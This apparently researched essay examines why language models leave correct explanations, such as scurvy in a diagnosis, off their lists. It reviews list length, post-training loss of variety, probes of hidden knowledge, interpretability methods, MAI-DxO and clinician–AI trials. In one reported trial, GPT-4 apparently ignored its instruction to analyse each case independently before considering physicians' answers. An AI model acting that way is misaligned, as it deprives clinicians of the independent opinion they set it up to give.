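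Longer lists can recover many of the answers a model omits. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), models listed as many answers as they could to simple questions with many valid answers. The first ten answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 48% of the valid answers, the first 20 covered 67% and the first 50 covered 89%. Ten answers could not have covered much more than 60%, so most of the answers missing at that point were missing because the list was short. A doctor who asks for five diagnoses imposes the same kind of limit. Asking for 50 would bring in more correct diagnoses, but also many not worth considering, which the doctor would have to sort through.

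### Less variety after post-training

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to make it a useful assistant, a stage called *post-training*. Post-training usually includes imitating good answers, learning from comparisons in which people or other models pick the better of two answers, and receiving rewards for answers that pass a check. It often makes a model's answers more alike, which can make an unusual explanation less likely to appear.

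In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked this loss across 13 versions of Olmo 3, whose developers publish its intermediate stages. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and estimated how many distinct meanings the answers contained. The average fell from about 3.4 before post-training to 1.8 after it. On simple mathematics problems it was 1.3. The wording often stayed varied or became more varied, so a user could read several answers that looked different but made the same point.

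The training data appeared to matter as much as the method. A version that imitated the written reasoning of two other models lost 62% of its original variety at that stage of training. Another version, which learned from a broader set of examples, lost 38% at the same stage and another 23 points when it learned from preferences. Versions that skipped both stages and learned only from rewards kept 93% on average. Turning off written reasoning in the finished model did not restore the variety.

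Some of this loss is desirable. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model was right in 56% of single attempts and the finished reasoning model in 93%, largely because it dropped wrong answers that the original mixed in with right ones. But on a test of following instructions, about 83% of the loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers. In diagnosis, the loss helps if it removes an implausible disease from a list, but not if it removes scurvy from the bruised man's list. None of the 15 tasks was diagnosis, so it is unclear which effect would be larger there.

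Post-training doesn't always make a model's answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the data, answers can be more varied than they should be. In those cases, a loss of variety wouldn't explain a missing diagnosis.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the loss of variety in models' answers to a preference among the people who compare answers during post-training. They tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, so models learn to favour typical answers. If this applies to medical answers, models could favour common diagnoses for reasons unrelated to the patient.

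They propose asking the model for several responses in one answer, each with a probability. A doctor could ask for ten possible diagnoses and the probability of each. If scurvy appeared on the list, its probability would help show whether the model had omitted it earlier because it assigned it a low probability or for another reason.

Verbalized sampling may be no better at finding missing answers than asking for a complete list. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, GPT-4o's first 20 answers covered 67% of the valid ones after a plain request to list them all, and 56% with the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt. For Llama, the figures were 67% and 60%. With up to 1,000 answers, both prompts covered more than 90% in both models, so the models could produce most of the answers missing from the short lists.

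## Looking for an unlisted hypothesis inside the model

Probes may help to show whether a model had already connected scurvy with the patient before the doctor typed the word. At each layer, a model represents every token of its input as a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, which the next layer updates. Researchers train these small classifiers on hidden states to detect some property. The usual kind computes

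*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*x* + *b*))),

where *x* is the hidden state, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from labelled examples.

To look for scurvy, a researcher could train a probe on hidden states from descriptions that never name the disease, some of patients who have it and some of patients who don't. The researcher would then apply the probe to the bruised man's case, just before the model starts its list. A high score would mean that the hidden state contained information pointing to scurvy before anyone mentioned it.

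That still doesn't show that the model represented scurvy, because the hidden state also encodes the toast, the bruises and the clotting tests, and the probe may have learned to combine these itself. The same problem may arise in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), where two models missed nearly every collapsed lung on chest X-rays, but probes on their last layer detected the condition with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.75. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The signal was strongest in early layers and faded towards the output in the failing models, but was strongest in late layers in models that answered well. Because it peaked so early in the failing models, it may reflect the image more than any diagnosis.

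### Right answers missing from 1,000 samples

The best-known evidence that models hold more than they express comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to some way of scoring answers:

*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

*K* is 1 when every right answer outranks every wrong one. A model has *hidden knowledge* if a score based on its hidden states gives a higher average *K* than any score based on its output probabilities.

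Gekhman and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, small models from 2023 and 2024, on roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product makers, record labels and book authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and had another model grade them. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it by hand.

They used two kinds of external score. One was the probability that the model would write the answer. The other was the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct, which is close to a named rating. The internal score came from a probe on the hidden state after the model had read both the question and the answer.

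One question for Gemma was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Volvo Buses** | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **Volvo** | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| **BMW Group** | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| **BMW engines** | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
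| **BMW** | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| **Stellantis** | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked it first.

The probe gave a higher average *K* than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The probability of "True" was always the best external score, so asking the model whether an answer was true revealed some knowledge that its own answers did not.

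All 1,000 samples were wrong for 56% of the questions. The probe nevertheless ranked the added right answer above every wrong one in 9% of all questions. This falls to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The 9% amounts to about 16% of the questions with no right sample (9/56), and a random ranking would do that well only if each question had about five wrong candidates. A thousand guesses at an obscure author probably produce many more than five. However, the added answers came from a database, so their form may have differed from that of the samples, which could have affected the ranking. Adding a wrong name from the same database would help test for this.

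Using the probe to pick among the samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues also added the missing correct answers, accuracy reached 32.0%. Most of the possible gain depended on someone supplying the answer, as the doctor does with scurvy.

### How much of the signal belongs to the model?

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a later paper that shares three authors with *Inside-Out*, found large recall failures in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 without using probes. It makes the earlier results look less mysterious, because it suggests that a different prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals.

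Another possibility is that probes partly detect how easy a question is. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using its hidden state after it had read only the question. Probes trained on a different model's hidden states usually did about as well. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's hidden state helped predict another's success. On questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, probes on a model's own states did about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics.

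This does not refute Gekhman and colleagues, because their measure compares answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot change the ranking. But it suggests a control for diagnosis, which is to check whether scurvy can be detected just as well from a second model's hidden states. If it can, the probe may be detecting how strongly the case description points to scurvy, regardless of what the first model inferred from it.

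Nor does predicting whether a model's answer will be right identify a hypothesis the model left out, such as a disease missing from a diagnosis. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states 48 tokens into a response, before any answer had appeared, predicted with an AUC of 0.758 whether the eventual answer would be right. A language model fine-tuned to read the visible text did better.

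### Evidence behind a misplaced threshold

A model's yes/no answers can also hide information in its output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked the very small model Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and each of the others contained one change that made it invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

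It would be natural to conclude that the model had hidden the answer. But Villuri and colleagues also looked at the margin between its scores for the two words,

*m* = *z*(YES) − *z*(NO).

The margin, *m*, was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887. The model answers "YES" whenever *m* is above zero, and *m* was above zero for all 1,200, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above it. Raising the threshold to about 2.9 increased accuracy to 81% on types of argument that Villuri and colleagues had not used to choose the threshold. Including four worked examples in the prompt did equally well, mainly by lowering the average margin to zero.

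The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 in this model but only 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to distinguish three reasons a model's answers might be uninformative.

| Reason | Margin ranks answers well? | Probe ranks answers well? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscalibrated** | Yes | Yes | Moving the threshold |
| **Concealed** | No | Yes | Access to hidden states |
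| **Absent** | No | No | Neither |

A model that says yes to both scurvy and Cushing's syndrome may therefore still favour scurvy. If the margins were 6 for scurvy and 3 for Cushing's syndrome, the yes/no answers would hide a clear preference that anyone with access to the output probabilities could see. Ratings given alongside a foil measure the same preference less precisely.

A misplaced threshold cannot explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, though, because *K* depends only on the order of the scores. Their probe also outperformed the probability of "True". The probe itself has a threshold problem in the Volvo example, where it ranks all six answers correctly but scores each below 0.5, so a yes/no reading would reject even "Volvo Buses".

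The two studies' results may differ because obscure facts and logic puzzles draw on different abilities, or because the probes were trained differently. Villuri and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and only on artificial tasks, so it is unclear how their results apply to a large model diagnosing a patient.

Their controls are still useful. When they removed the premises, a probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises included. Much of the signal came from how plausible a conclusion sounded by itself. A probe might likewise give scurvy a high score after any description of a tired patient. In another test, models wrote their own conclusions, and ten visible features such as length and format predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

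### A probe that has been given the name

In both *Inside-Out* and the logic experiments, the model reads the candidate answer before the probe scores it, so the model may have connected the answer with the question only after reading it. As with a named rating, a high score is therefore evidence that the model recognizes the answer, not that it was considering the answer beforehand.

This may matter little for an isolated fact, such as who makes the B58, but in a diagnosis the word "scurvy" may itself trigger the inference.

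Researchers can avoid supplying a candidate by training a probe to choose among many. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe picked the right answer from about 50 possibilities in 73.9% of trials the model had answered wrongly, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The right answer was still present in the model's last layer, but the model did not use it. The task involved competing variables, not explanations, so the result shows only that this kind of failure can happen.

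### Diagnoses that are active before anyone names them

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in medicine in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model with a *replacement model* built from 30 million *features*, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. They labelled a feature by looking at the texts that activated it, then traced which features influenced one another in producing an answer.

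In the main medical example, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model has to name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers are visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

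The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but features for it were active, including some that respond most strongly to the word itself. This is better evidence than a probe trained on similar patients would give, because the features got their labels from other texts. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were active too.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. Its most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. So the preeclampsia features had been steering the question, and another diagnosis that was already active could steer it when they were suppressed. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) compares this to a differential diagnosis but notes that the features reconstruct the model only approximately.

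However, the model named preeclampsia in its next sentence. The example shows that a diagnosis can influence a model's choices before it appears in the text, but not that this happens with diagnoses that never appear. The example is also a textbook case, and the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

An active feature does not always mean that the model is seriously considering a diagnosis. For a woman with a sudden severe headache, features for meningitis symptoms were active even though meningitis was not particularly likely. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, features for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) helped produce a question about chest pain, but they received only weak input from his symptoms. A scurvy feature could become active because scurvy and bruises often occur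 together in text. To rule this out, a researcher would check the same feature in patients who bruise for other reasons, then suppress it in the bruised man's case and see whether anything changed.

### Reading hidden states without choosing a candidate

Newer methods produce words from a hidden state, so researchers don't have to decide in advance to look for scurvy. Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the *Jacobian lens*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens estimates how much a hidden state tends to raise the chance of that word appearing now or later, using effects averaged over 1,000 prompts. It then ranks the words the model is disposed to produce, even if the model never produces them.

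In one debugging example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reading code that contained a bug, and the lens showed that the model had detected it. A tester could also use the lens on the checkout incident, looking for "disk" or "backup" before the agent writes its three hypotheses.

Finding nothing would be harder to interpret, because the basic lens covers only single tokens and many diseases have longer names. Information can also affect an answer without its label appearing in the lens. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 when the events in a passage took place, and "past" appeared in the lens as the model read. When they asked it to predict the next word of the same passage, "past" did not appear, although the prediction was in the right tense.

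The lens may also help explain generation failure. The researchers split the model's representation of each concept into a part that the lens can express and a remainder. The expressible part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. If scurvy were present mainly in the remainder, a probe might detect it easily while the model was unlikely to write it.

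In commentaries on the work by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports replicating some of the findings on a model with public weights. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* cautions that the lens captures only an approximation of the concepts a model is working with.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that turns a model's hidden state into several sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe the state, and another learns to rebuild the state from the description. The first copy gets a higher reward when the second rebuilds the state more accurately.

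They used this to repeat an earlier finding by Lindsey and colleagues about poetry. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, it already represented "rabbit" as the line's final word. When they edited the description to say "mouse" and changed the hidden state to match, the rhyme changed about half the time. This supports the idea that newer models also represent words well before writing them, but a planned rhyme is much simpler than a diagnosis.

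The descriptions sometimes contain false details that fit the general theme, such as a king from the right dynasty whom the text never mentions. This kind of error would be a serious problem in diagnosis, because the copy that writes the description has medical knowledge and could infer scurvy from a hidden state that encodes only the diet and the bruises.

### What would support unawareness

No published study appears to have used any of these methods on a diagnosis or a bug that a model had omitted. The best evidence that the model was unaware of scurvy would be a change in its hidden states once the doctor names the disease. Before then, the hidden states would contain no trace of scurvy, and suppressing its features would change neither the list nor the tests the model orders. Afterward, the features would become active, draw on the diet and the clotting tests, and raise scurvy's rating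 well above a foil's. If suppressing the features before the doctor named scurvy changed which tests the model ordered, scurvy was already affecting its assessment.

Low prior belief would be harder to recognise, because a feature's strength is not a probability. Adapting the preeclampsia experiment, a researcher could suppress leukaemia and the model's other leading diagnoses and see whether scurvy takes their place. If it does, and scurvy's features were weakly active from the start, that would suggest the model had ranked scurvy low. A generation failure could also produce this result, so the researcher would still need the model's probabilities for scurvy and the competing diagnoses.

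Finding no trace of a hypothesis is stronger evidence that the model was not considering it if the method rarely misses hypotheses that are present. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the model was considering scurvy, and the method falsely detects scurvy in 5% of cases where the model was not considering it. If the method detects scurvy in 90% of cases where the model was considering it, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 10% (0.10/1.05). If it detects scurvy in only 25% of those cases, the probability falls only to about 44% (0.75/1.70).

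Researchers could estimate the detection rate on cases where the model lists scurvy, but the estimate would probably be too high. In the X-ray study, the signal for a collapsed lung was weaker in the models that failed to report it. A fairer check would use cases where the model lists scurvy in only a few of 100 runs. The hidden state at the end of the prompt is essentially the same in every run because sampling has not yet begun, so researchers would be looking for scurvy in a state that usually leads the model to omit it.

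## What each reading implies for using these models

A doctor using a chatbot cannot inspect its hidden states and will rarely know why a diagnosis is missing from its list. The best remedy depends on the cause, but some remedies work for more than one cause.

| Remedy | Generation failure | Low prior belief | Unawareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More samples, longer lists** | Often brings up the explanation | Brings it up low on the list | Seldom helps |
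| **Prompts by category** | Helps | Brings it up with a low probability | Helps if the model has the concept |
| **Local base rates, cost of a miss** | Little effect | Helps | No effect until somebody names the explanation |
| **Retrieval, outside lists, specialists** | Helps | Helps if they bring new evidence | Helps |

### More lists and more models

If the model has the explanation but doesn't write it, the easiest remedy is to give it more chances. The doctor can enter the case in several new conversations, rewording it each time, and merge the lists. She can also ask for 20 diagnoses instead of five, or for at least one infection, one cancer, one nutritional cause and one poison. An engineer with a slow checkout page could ask for a cause that involves a scheduled job, which might bring up the afternoon backup. General guidance from DiagGuard helped debugging agents in much the same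 way.

The merged list will contain many poor candidates, so it needs to be checked separately. In a new conversation, the user can ask the model to rate how well each candidate fits the findings, wording the question the same way each time. This uses the model's ability to judge explanations it seldom suggests unprompted.

In *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025) tried three prompts on records from 1,000 hospital admissions. One prompt asked the models for as many diagnoses as possible, then for more complex diseases that might also be present, and then for a check that no abnormal result had been missed. The share of recorded diagnoses that the models found varied significantly with the prompt. The best model, Gemini 2.5, found 97.4% of the recorded diagnoses that a judge model considered possible to infer from the record.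 But Sarvari and Al-fagih, who work for the company Rhazes AI, did not count wrong diagnoses, so we can't tell from their results how many poor suggestions a doctor would have to read.

Pooling several models' answers can help even if the list stays the same length. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), a single model's top five diagnoses included the correct one in 59.0% of cases on average. The top five of a pooled list included it in 69.1% of cases with two models, 75.3% with three and 78.0% with four. The gain did not come only from GPT-4, the strongest model. Groups of three without it still reached 70.0%, compared with 54.6% for single models.

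Two models together would have covered about 83% of cases (1 − 0.41²) if they had missed cases independently and the pooled list had kept every entry. The actual figure is lower because models tend to miss the same cases and because combining the lists pushes some correct diagnoses out of the top five. Current models miss fewer diagnoses than those of 2024, so pooling them probably adds less.

### How MAI-DxO keeps alternatives in play

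Microsoft's MAI-DxO combines several of these steps. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe an early version in which one language model plays five doctors:

- **Dr. Hypothesis** keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions and updates it after every finding.
- **Dr. Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading conditions.
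- **Dr. Challenger** looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could prove it wrong.
- **Dr. Stewardship** suggests cheaper tests when they would be equally informative.
- **Dr. Checklist** checks that test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to request everything else from a second model that has access to the full case. If the system orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the second model generates a realistic result, because "not available" would reveal that the test doesn't lead toward the diagnosis. The system ends by giving a single diagnosis.

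| System, running on o3 | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| **o3 alone** | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| **One panel** | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| **Several panels and a final selection** | 85.5% | $7,184 |

One panel produced a statistically significant saving but not a significant gain in accuracy. Several panels did produce a significant gain, which supports repeated runs with a separate selection step as a remedy. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, and weaker models gained more.

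In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. By itself, o3 settled on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis suggested possible exposure to a poison in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test supported the diagnosis. The panel's total cost was $795.

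Both attempts used the same model, so it already had the knowledge it needed, and the panel's instructions led it to use that knowledge. Those instructions could not add knowledge of a disease the model had never learned about, because Dr. Challenger and Dr. Hypothesis are the same model. Since the panel tracks only three conditions, it can also drop a fourth unless a later finding brings it back. These results compare the whole panel with o3 alone, so they don't show which of the five roles mattered most.

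Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO was correct in 83% of the complex cases. Physicians were correct in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was correct in 80% and physicians in 47%. The physicians worked alone, whereas in practice they could have called a specialist. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), performance depends heavily on the underlying model, and the gains are limited in emergencies.

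*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* acknowledges that none of the 304 complex cases involves a healthy patient, so the study could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses disease in healthy people. A system designed to keep alternatives open might do this often. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital that will compare MAI-DxO's assessments with physicians'.

### When the model considers the explanation unlikely

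If a low prior explains the omission, the doctor should check whether that prior suits her patients. Suppose the model gives scurvy a probability of 1.5% from its frequency in the general population, but the doctor runs a clinic for isolated older men, where it is ten times as common relative to the alternatives. Multiplying the odds by ten raises the probability to about 13%. Doing this calculation outside the model is safer, since models can react too strongly or too weakly to a stated base rate. The doctor shouldn't make the correction if the model has already taken the patient's isolation into account.

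A disease can also be worth checking for even when it really is improbable. If a test costs *c* and missing the disease costs *L* more than finding it, a perfectly accurate test is worth ordering when the probability of the disease is above *c*/*L*. Say a vitamin C level costs $50 and missing scurvy costs the equivalent of $5,000. The threshold is 1%, so the doctor should order the test even if the probability of scurvy is only 1.5%. A list of the five most likely diagnoses doesn't account for the harm of missing each one, so she should also ask the model which conditions would be most harmful to miss.

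There is little direct evidence that either correction improves diagnosis with language models. The MAI-DxO results suggest that a system can take the cost of tests into account without losing much accuracy. One version with a budget was correct in 79.9% of cases at an average cost of $2,396, about half the cost of the panel without a budget. But this version accounted for the cost of testing, not the harm of missing a disease. The cases were also chosen for being difficult and instructive. A model biased toward rare diseases would do well on them and might do badly in an ordinary clinic, where the base rates are very different.

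### When the explanation has to come from outside

If the model is unaware of the correct explanation, something else has to supply it. One option is *retrieval*, in which software searches a set of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. The search has to start from the findings, because the user doesn't know which explanation to search for. For the bruised man, a search for bruising with normal platelets and clotting times might find a textbook table that includes scurvy.

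Sarvari and Al-fagih gave GPT-4o the normal ranges for laboratory tests, because many of the diagnoses that models missed depended on reading a test result correctly. The share of diagnoses found rose by only 0.8 percentage points on average, and it did not rise significantly unless the judge model also received the ranges. GPT-4o probably knew most of these ranges already. Retrieval should help more with information that a model could not have learned, such as the release notes for last week's version of a software library, but this experiment didn't test that.

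Another option is to ask a person. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, 2025) combined lists of diagnoses from five models with 40,762 lists that physicians had written for 2,133 online cases. They matched synonyms using a medical dictionary, scored each diagnosis 1/*r*, where *r* was its rank on the list, and gave more weight to more accurate sources. Groups of physicians and models diagnosed the cases more accurately than physicians or models alone.

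The five models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, usually in first place. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in about 51% of all cases, so the cases that models missed were harder for physicians too. Even with the strongest model, both the model and a single physician would miss the correct diagnosis in about a quarter of cases. A specialist might do better than these physicians, whose experience varied.

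Asking a specialist about every patient would be expensive, so the doctor needs a rule for when to refer a patient. She could ask the model for its residual probability and refer the patient whenever it exceeds, for example, 25%. Suppose the list lacks the correct diagnosis for 20 of 100 patients. If the rule flags 60% of those 20 and 15% of the other 80, it produces 24 referrals, half of them for patients with a missing diagnosis. But if the model can't detect that a diagnosis is missing, its residual may be no higher for those 20 patients. The rule would then do no better than picking 24 patients at random, and about five of the referrals would be useful.

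The trigger for referral should therefore include signs that don't depend on one model's estimate of its own ignorance. The doctor could also refer a patient when several models disagree, when no listed diagnosis explains an important finding, or when treatment for the leading diagnosis fails.

### The correct diagnosis on the list may go unused

All these remedies are meant to show the user the correct explanation, but the user still has to choose it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested how well radiologists do this. They gave 101 radiologists the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to the group without help.

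| Advice from GPT-4 | How often the advice was correct | Change in radiologists' accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single diagnosis** | 75% | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| **Five ranked diagnoses** | 65% first, 80% anywhere | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| **One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning** | 80% | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

The five-item list contained the correct diagnosis more often than the single suggestion, but it didn't help radiologists more. When the first item on the list was wrong, radiologists gave that wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. When GPT-4 suggested only one diagnosis and it was wrong, they followed it 25% to 31% of the time. They may have treated the list as a sign that GPT-4 had already considered and rejected the alternatives.

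The comparison is less reliable than the number of radiologists suggests, because the first item was wrong in only seven cases and the single diagnosis in only five. Some of the wrong first items may have been more convincing than the wrong single diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning's advantage also came partly from better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect.

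A doctor who asks for a longer list should still not rely on its order. She can ask the model for the findings for and against each diagnosis. Or she can have it list the diagnoses in random order, then rank them herself before looking at the model's ranking.

### Who should write a list first

The model should write its first list of possible explanations before it sees the user's hypothesis. A clinician's incomplete list can lead a model to omit a diagnosis it would otherwise have included, and labelling that list as uncertain prevented this in only some models. Leaving the hypothesis out at first loses nothing, because the user can add it later.

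It is less clear whether the clinician should also commit to an answer before reading the model's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to two workflows with a customised version of GPT-4. In the model-first group, physicians entered the case and read the model's analysis before answering. In the clinician-first group, they answered using conventional resources, pasted the case and their answers into the model, and then revised their answers. The scores in the table measure diagnostic reasoning on a 19-point scale, not the share of diagnoses that were correct.

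In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues tested a clinician-first workflow with GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases. The 97 participants listed up to three diagnoses, and those in the AI group could revise their answers after seeing GPT-5's suggestion. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that gave physicians access to a chatbot and let them decide how to use it.

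| Trial and workflow | Without AI | With AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2024 trial, free use of a chatbot** | 74% | 76% | 16 points above physicians without it |
| **Everett and colleagues, model first** | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| **Everett and colleagues, clinician first** | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| **Bentegeac and colleagues, clinician first** | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

(The abstract of *From Tool to Teammate* gives 90% for the model alone.)

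The three-point difference between the model-first and clinician-first groups was not statistically significant, but model-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

The clinician-first result may understate how well that order can work. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested it didn't. Each group therefore had only one independent opinion, from whichever of the two answered first. Some clinician-first participants broke the rules by pasting in only the case, without their own answers, which would have kept both opinions independent.

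Bentegeac and colleagues came closer to that design, because GPT-5's suggestions were fixed in advance and could not depend on what participants wrote. In the AI group, the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis rose from 25.4% to 57.5% after participants saw the suggestions. That rise probably overstates the benefit, because the group without AI scored 37.2%, about 20 points lower than the AI group's final score. Participants who expected help may have put less effort into their first answers.

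Even then, people may not accept a correct diagnosis. When participants' first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected it in 85 of 178 cases. Only 1 of 69 correct first answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion, but the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so the risk from a wrong suggestion is probably higher than 1 in 69.

On this evidence, it seems most sensible for the doctor to write a short list of possible diagnoses while the model works from the case alone, and then compare the two lists. The doctor can then ask the model, in a new conversation, to assess all the candidates together, without saying who proposed each one. No trial in the table tested exactly this procedure.

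### Why agreement is weak support

A doctor who suspects scurvy may ask the model about it and take a yes as a second opinion. With the invented rates used earlier, a yes only doubles the odds that she is right. A yes is even weaker evidence if she tries several diagnoses and remembers only the one that got a yes. If she asks about five wrong diagnoses and each has an independent 30% chance of getting a yes, she will get at least one yes 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵).

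She should therefore decide which alternative diagnoses to include before asking, and compare all the answers. A better question is which finding or test would best distinguish scurvy from the alternatives. The vitamin C level then provides evidence that does not depend on whether the model tends to agree with what she suggests.

A model's ability to recognise the correct explanation also helps only if somebody suggests that explanation. Suppose a model omits the correct diagnosis for 20 of 100 patients and would recognise 90% of those diagnoses if asked. If a physician thinks of the missing diagnosis 34% of the time, roughly the rate in Zöller and colleagues' study, recognition can help with about six patients (20 × 0.34 × 0.9), and even then the model only confirms what the physician already suspected. If a patient using the model at home would think of it 2% of the time, recognition helps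 in about one case in 280.

### The cost of a 50-item checklist

A checklist can supply explanations that a user wouldn't think to ask about. Suppose a clinic keeps a list of 50 conditions that doctors often overlook, and software queries the model about each one separately for every patient. If the model flags 90% of the conditions a patient has and 10% of those the patient doesn't have, a patient with none of the 50 will get five false leads on average (50 × 0.1).

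Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on *q*, the share of patients whose correct diagnosis is on the checklist but missing from the model's own list. If each patient has at most one such diagnosis, the average numbers of leads per patient are

true leads = 0.9*q*

false leads = 0.1(50 − *q*).

The table shows outcomes for 100 patients, assuming that following up each lead confirms it or rules it out and costs either $20 for a simple blood test or $500 for a scan.

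| *q* | Leads to follow up | Missed diagnoses found | Cost per diagnosis found, $20 leads | Cost per diagnosis found, $500 leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 516 | 18 | About $570 | About $14,300 |
| **5%** | 504 | 4.5 | $2,240 | $56,000 |
| **1%** | 501 | 0.9 | About $11,100 | About $278,000 |

With simple blood tests, the checklist looks worthwhile for patients whose illness has remained unexplained, if finding a missed diagnosis is worth more than $570. Using it for everyone who comes to a clinic with a cough makes much less sense, because *q* may be well below 1%. The calculation leaves out the anxiety that false leads cause and the risks of invasive tests, so it understates the checklist's drawbacks. Asking the patient a question is often the best first step, as it was in the hand sanitizer case.

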